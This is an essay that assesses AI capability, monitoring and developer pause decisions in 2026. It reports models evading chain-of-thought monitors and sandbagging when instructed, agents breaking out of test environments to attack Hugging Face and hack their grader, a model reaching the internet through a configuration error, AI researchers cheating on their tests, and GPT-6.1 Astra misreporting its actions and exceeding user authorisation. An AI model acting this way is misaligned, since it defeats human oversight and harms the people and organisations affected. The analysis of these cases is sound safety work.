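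METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The inference is reasonable but relies on the trend continuing, whereas a direct test should be able to catch an unexpected jump in ability. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information, although METR reports that the company's review did not change any conclusion.

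METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI and METR could catch it cheating and hiding misconduct, they would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected misconduct is therefore ambiguous unless testers can also show that their detection still works.

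### Better aligned and harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

But Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers monitor such models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself as it works on a problem. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

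OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. Such tests measure whether the model can evade a monitor, not whether it is inclined to. Even so, if monitors that read the chain of thought produced some of the flags, flags could have fallen partly because those monitors missed misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought.

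Astra uses a looped transformer, in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning before writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts did not necessarily think this made Astra harder to monitor, but were more worried that rivals would copy the design and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. No test of Astra could confirm this forecast, because it is about what competitors will do.

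Astra's results support the claim that capability is growing faster than control, but they compare only two models from one company. Monitorability also depends partly on choices such as how a developer designs and trains a model, so a more capable model need not be harder to monitor.

### Using AI to correct AI

Results on correcting known faults are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI systems could do some alignment work themselves. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattering users, inventing facts and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching the research literature, proposing ways to retrain a small open-weight model, testing them and sharing the results.

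The researchers scored each method on three to five tests of the failure. They averaged the improvements by multiplying them together (a geometric mean), so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more test hidden from the AI researchers.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and improved results on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team had asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

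The contest was unequal. The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and see the experiment mainly as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for humans to refine.

Some of the fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell on all ten models, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance, so it could only rule out a collapse in ability.

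All these models were small, but a further trial was closer to the real problem of aligning a system stronger than the one doing the work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated test of alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

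The team found that the AIs doing the research cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods reported as best involved cheating. In an earlier study of automated research, Anthropic found that the AI cheated in ways its designers had not anticipated, and concluded that the main difficulty was now designing good tests rather than proposing and trying ideas.

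That difficulty limits how far the result extends. A test of deception exists only because people already know that models deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that where no clear test exists, AI-generated safety research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Developers train the systems to produce work that human reviewers accept, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also repeat one another's errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

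If humans can't follow the research that makes a system safe, they may control known failures better but understand less about why it works. Experience so far gives this argument some support. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred sets of jargon-filled changes for people to review. Researchers who read these records often came away with mistaken impressions, and they found it hard to predict when a model would cheat.

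### Effects on society

Laboratory tests are least useful for predicting how AI will affect society. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The share was 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023 but is now about 7 per cent, and the median expert expects it to stay close to that level until 2040. Some respondents attributed the low share to AI, and others to the wider economy.

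Nobody can score the 2040 forecast yet, and even a correct forecast wouldn't show that the experts understood the cause. Testing a model couldn't establish the cause either, because employers decide whom to hire. Economists would need to compare companies or occupations that adopted AI at different rates to learn how much it contributed.

### Why measurement cannot set the required level

Nobody can say how large the gap between capability and understanding is, because the two have no common unit. An extra hour of time horizon can't be compared with an extra word read from a model's internal activity. The claim that capability is advancing faster than understanding therefore combines several claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

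The evidence that understanding is falling behind ability is strongest for monitoring, which became less reliable from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and for measuring ability, since the most capable models now cheat on the tests or exceed what the tests can measure. Correcting failures that are already defined is getting faster and cheaper. Researchers are getting better at explaining models, though from a low starting point, and they have no agreed measure of how much of a model they can explain. They also have no agreed measure of what share of a model's surprising behaviour is still undiscovered, or of how well anyone foresees the model's effects on society.

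Better measures would not settle how much understanding is enough. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of a model's attempts at sabotage, about ten in every 1,000 attempts will succeed. That might be tolerable if the model is sorting a company's photographs, but not if it is running a city's electricity supply. Experiments can estimate the share of attempts caught, and perhaps how often the model tries, but the people whom the sabotage would affect have to decide whether ten successes are acceptable.

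## What AI developers have done in practice

AI developers currently decide how much understanding is enough, and the people whom a faulty model might harm have little say. Developers made this decision in public several times in 2026. In each case, a company could train or release a model that it admitted it did not fully understand or control, and it decided whether to do so.

### Pledges to pause

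Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that the policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from biosafety rules in American laboratories. A level 2 model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search would. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. These levels are capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which a company needs further safeguards or evidence. The policy also made further development depend on understanding, since it committed Anthropic to pause if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post.

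The policy had some effect. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was almost ready for release, rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a large investment round. He delayed the release anyway, a decision he called painful. After nearly a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay was short, and the episode is little evidence of what the company would have done if the tests had confirmed the danger.

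In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because testers thought the model might help novices build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not produced the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised as part of that definition. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version set capability thresholds for level 4. The company had applied its level 3 safeguards but weakened its commitment to prepare for level 4.

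Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It would still delay a dangerous model while the company has a significant lead, but not once a rival has caught up.

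Kaplan was arguing from replaceability, and he may be right that one company's pause achieves little if others carry on. But a promise that lapses when a rival catches up gives the public no protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion the month it withdrew it, though the post concedes this doesn't prove the money caused the change.

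OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter on paper. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose dangerous abilities reach a threshold called High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a second threshold, Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough, but the company's leaders can reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees the leaders.

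### The attack on Hugging Face

Thresholds like these depend mainly on what a model can do, but in July 2026 OpenAI had problems with what its models did while it was still testing or trying them out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

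A far more serious failure came to light the same month. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Without being asked to, the agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. This is one executive's forecast, which no test has confirmed.

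OpenAI later said that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would probably have prevented the attack. Inside the laboratory, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi adds that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed only after the attack. Interpretability might have helped explain why the agents cooperated, but more thorough supervision could have stopped them even if no one knew why they cooperated.

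Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had misconfigured. In a letter to Congress, it said such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked the letter back, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Google and Meta have also reported unforeseen or forbidden actions by models in tests, according to Tahiti Infos'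 *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, so one company's carelessness can't explain all the incidents.

### OpenAI's first pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

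For a short time, OpenAI carried the burden of proof. It acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that Astra was above it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller runs continued. It had also isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. If monitors raised an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

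OpenAI wrote that this work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models used. The estimate is the company's own and varies between tasks, but a continuing expense is a better sign of commitment than a statement of concern.

Anthropic at first took a different position, saying on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). METR later questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. By the end of the month, Anthropic too had halted some hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Fortune (2026) adds that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, and had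 cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and use them to run commands on the host computer. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the company's first warning.

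OpenAI justified the release with tests of its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore relies on further filters and monitoring, and gave the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. The safeguards sometimes interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

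The company also built a trap from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the attack on Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but less so if it recognised the trap, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have recognised Anthropic's blackmail test.

OpenAI released Astra even though the company's own tests had found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI defines the Critical threshold by what a model can do to other people's computers, so a model doesn't reach it by becoming harder to monitor. The company judged that better alignment and more layers of monitoring made up for the reduced monitorability. That may be correct, but it meant OpenAI was relying more on alignment while one of the main ways of checking alignment was getting weaker.

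### A second pause and why it ended

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run and paused all other training, testing and internal use in which its most capable models worked with tools. According to Business Standard, OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

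OpenAI resumed training frontier AI models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause over security concerns. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing.

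These grounds all concern containment. They would satisfy someone who thinks control is enough, but not someone who wants developers to know why a model tried to get out before they train a stronger one. The word "trivially" also does not rule out routes that are difficult but possible. A search by today's agents can miss flaws that more capable agents might find, and the training was meant to make them more capable.

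OpenAI explained its reasons on 23 October, more than three weeks after it resumed, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described flaws they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the organisations had not verified this.

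### A finished model left on the shelf

During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing them. But according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which an agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful but also more likely to push through limits that its user meant to keep.

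The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It is also the clearest recent example of a company withholding a model because of its own test results, before the model had harmed the public.

However, caution partly coincided with commercial interest, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its work and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The decision also applied to release, not development. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company would continue to refine the underlying system, which may go into later versions, while it investigated why the model had become worse at staying within limits. OpenAI could measure this decline but did not yet know its cause.

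### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then. He called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for what supporters call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

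Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the CEO as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that it also delayed the general release of some advanced models until it was better at detecting misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

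Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. But the same post gives evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

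The immediate cost is harder to see. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Anthropic announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Delaying pre-training mostly affects products that customers would not see for months.

Mythos itself is probably a better example of restraint that required a sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. The delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it was far longer than the one-week delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had a lead it could give up at the time, which fits the rule in the new policy.

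Anthropic also introduced a waiting period to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, which in its full form happens without human involvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. This gives people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Safety research is exempt, but Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and methods for making models more reliable can also make them more capable.

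A company can slow one training run while it prepares to speed up later ones. thezvi repeats complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its estimate that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. thezvi weighs these against decisions that cost Anthropic a good deal, such as holding back Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

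### Rivals that kept releasing

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. The commentary also quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

These releases don't show that Google was less careful. It may have tested the models thoroughly and found nothing alarming, found something and fixed it without announcing a pause, or had doubts and gone ahead. Companies have much more reason to publicise a pause than a decision to proceed despite misgivings, so the public record probably makes the industry look more restrained than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic also left most of their decisions to continue with other models unannounced.

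A company that slows down has to accept that customers can buy a rival's new model in the meantime, as they could buy Google's while GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased.

### Thresholds, incidents and competition

Some of these decisions suggest that thresholds work. By 2025 OpenAI required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level. It slowed work on Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, even though Astra had not attacked anyone. Test results also determined what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

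Other decisions followed incidents. OpenAI's two-week pause came after the attack on Hugging Face, and its 11-day pause began when a model got onto the internet. After the first of these, the company said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but he had written in September that the attack on Hugging Face was one of two reasons he had come to favour slowing down. OpenAI cited both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for its August 2026 slowdown, so that decision can't be attributed to the incident or to the model's abilities alone.

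The explanations are also compatible. Thresholds led companies to act on dangers they had already described, such as biological weapons and hacking, and incidents exposed others that the thresholds had missed, such as agents that cooperate during a test.

Competition seems to have influenced how long the companies were willing to wait. Anthropic cited it as the reason for dropping its pledge. The pauses in training ranged from 11 days to a planned minimum of six weeks, all shorter than the gap of a few months between the leading American developers. The pauses may have been short because the safety work needed no more time or because no company would have waited longer, and the record is consistent with both explanations.

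These companies held back until they judged for themselves that their control was good enough. None of them built and released everything it could as soon as it could, so the capacity view doesn't describe their conduct well. They also didn't wait for understanding in any demanding sense. OpenAI resumed training when it believed it could contain its models, and released Astra while the model was becoming harder to monitor.

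All but a few of these decisions date from July to November 2026, and nearly all come from two companies that were preparing to go public. None of them was made in the hardest situation, where a model has crossed a threshold, nothing has gone wrong yet, and a rival is about to take the lead.

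## What experts and the public say in surveys

The companies that paused in 2026 decided for themselves when to resume. Surveys give some idea of what other people would have chosen, although most measure whether people worry about AI, not where they think its development should stop. People who worry about AI may still want development to continue.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers were asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the usual objection that a careful laboratory would slow down while a careless rival carried on. The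 answers therefore show what pace researchers would like for the whole field, but not whether they think one company should slow down alone.

Researchers were evenly split between wanting faster and slower AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About 35 per cent wanted faster progress, about as many wanted slower, and 27 per cent preferred the current pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This time 34 per cent wanted faster progress, 34 per cent wanted slower, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

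Between the two surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The share of researchers who wanted progress to be much slower rose from 5 to 9 per cent, but the overall split hardly changed. Researchers may think safety work is a better remedy than delay, since 72 per cent wanted more of it.

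Researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect understanding of AI to catch up with its abilities on its own. *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the survey, lists the traits they most and least expected future AI systems to have. They expected systems that could talk like an expert on most topics, but systems that people could trust to explain their own actions accurately were among the least expected. Many researchers apparently foresaw this gap and still did not want to slow down.

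Small changes in wording can greatly change even experts' answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. Answers to the question about speed could be just as sensitive to wording.

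The sample also has limits. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 per cent replied. In 2023 it found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but people with strong views about risk may still have been more likely to reply. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. The answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face by more than 18 months.

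A newer survey found more support for restraint. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40 per cent wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to the Romanian site Playtech (*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted them to slow down or stop. The incidents of 2026 may have changed researchers' minds. But with 103 people, chance alone could shift a result by about 10 percentage points, and Cybernews and AI Impacts recruited from different pools.

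### What Americans say about speed and about superhuman AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. In February, 63 per cent said so, 19 per cent were content with the pace, 2 per cent called it too slow and 16 per cent were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly and about a quarter about right (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face and both of OpenAI's pauses in training came between the two polls, so the public's unease predates them and was not simply a reaction.

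People who say AI is developing "too quickly" may want to slow it slightly or ban it altogether. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about limits directly in a poll of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent wanted companies either to hold off building superhuman AI until somebody had proved that it was safe and that people could control it, or never to build it at all.

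That 64 per cent combines two groups. About 34 per cent would allow superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed that it could be made safe and controllable, which is close to the understanding view. The other 30 per cent would never allow it, however well its makers understood it.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He got that number by subtracting from 100 the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. But the full results, in the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 16 per cent would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and another 16 per cent took an ambiguous position.

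The pollsters also had people read a description of superhuman AI. It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but added that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. Reading that might reasonably have made people who had never thought about the subject more cautious.

In another part of the poll, people could support as many approaches as they liked. Among those who work on AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

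### How the options change the answer

Polls that force a choice avoid this problem, but their results depend on the alternative offered. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of such choices. Gallup offered one in a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. The Axios Harris 100 Poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), also offered one, as did a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

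| Poll | First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% | 9% |
| Axios Harris | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, despite mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
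| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful systems | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. It was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when it was mandatory standards. A proposal to ban local data centres also had more support on its own (57 per cent) than when standards were an alternative (38 per cent), according to the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

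Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in a September 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans for the same think tank, 63 per cent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. When the Future of Life Institute later let people choose development once safety was confirmed, only 30 per cent said it should never be developed. The polls were two years apart and worded differently, but many people who seem to want a ban probably want proof of safety first.

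The first two choices in the table are easy, because few people will defend mistakes or fewer safety rules. Competition with China makes the choice harder, although most voters in the Fox News survey still preferred care. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Those wishes can conflict, and Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when pollsters made people choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Giving up a lead in a survey has no consequences, though, and the same voters might feel differently if China actually pulled ahead.

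### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI's capabilities would grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

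The signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of AI company staff. The companies employ many thousands of other people, who may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter. Self-selection can badly skew measured opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median AI researcher answered 5 per cent to a very similar question in 2023.

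The letter is better evidence of what well-placed people were willing to admit. Its signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, who know more than almost anyone about what their companies can and can't control. They also have an interest in the remedy, because a limit that binds every rival hurts a company much less than pausing alone.

### Whether public refusal should limit what people build

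If a company fully understood a superintelligent system and could control it, the Americans who wanted confirmation of safety should be content, but those who would never allow superhuman AI would still object. This leaves open whether the company would have to stop if most people came to agree with the objectors.

People who argue from consent would say that understanding a risk doesn't entitle anyone to accept it on someone else's behalf. A surgeon who fully understands an operation still needs the patient's permission. A company that builds superintelligence exposes billions of people to whatever risk remains, and they can't refuse it as a patient can refuse surgery. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Vox in 2023 that power was already too concentrated for people even to suggest collectively that nobody should pursue such systems. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s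 AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" in addition to scientific consensus on safety.

Some objections to developing superhuman AI have little to do with accidents. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 61 per cent thought the transformation of human society and values was a good reason not to develop it. Better interpretability would not address this objection, because a system could transform society exactly as its makers had predicted.

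If everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive a car, since drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that people may impose a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits those exposed. Pedestrians, for example, face danger from traffic but also benefit from ambulances. Superintelligence might meet Hansson's condition if the cures it produced reached everyone and people who lost their jobs were compensated, but not if a few shareholders kept most of the gains.

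Majorities also misjudge new technology. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was against God's will, but most approved of it soon after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. A veto in 1969 would have prevented millions of births. But doctors gave IVF to couples who had asked for help, and people who disapproved could stay away from it, as nobody could from superintelligence. Majorities have also welcomed harmful products such as cigarettes, so their mistakes are a poor reason to leave the decision to builders, who make mistakes too and profit from going ahead.

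In a Future of Life Institute survey, 72 per cent of people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do wanted no superhuman AI, or none until its safety is confirmed, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. It is therefore not clear that people oppose superhuman AI out of ignorance. The test was not neutral, however, because it counted the claims that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down as correct. Self-described experts were more willing to let development continue. Portfolio cites a similar divide in a 2025 Pew survey, in which 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. Experts may see benefits that others miss, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their life's work.

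Public consent can also change. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) found that more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled, especially among young adults. A limit based on public consent should therefore come up for review, and developers should be slow to treat one favourable year as permission for something they can't undo.

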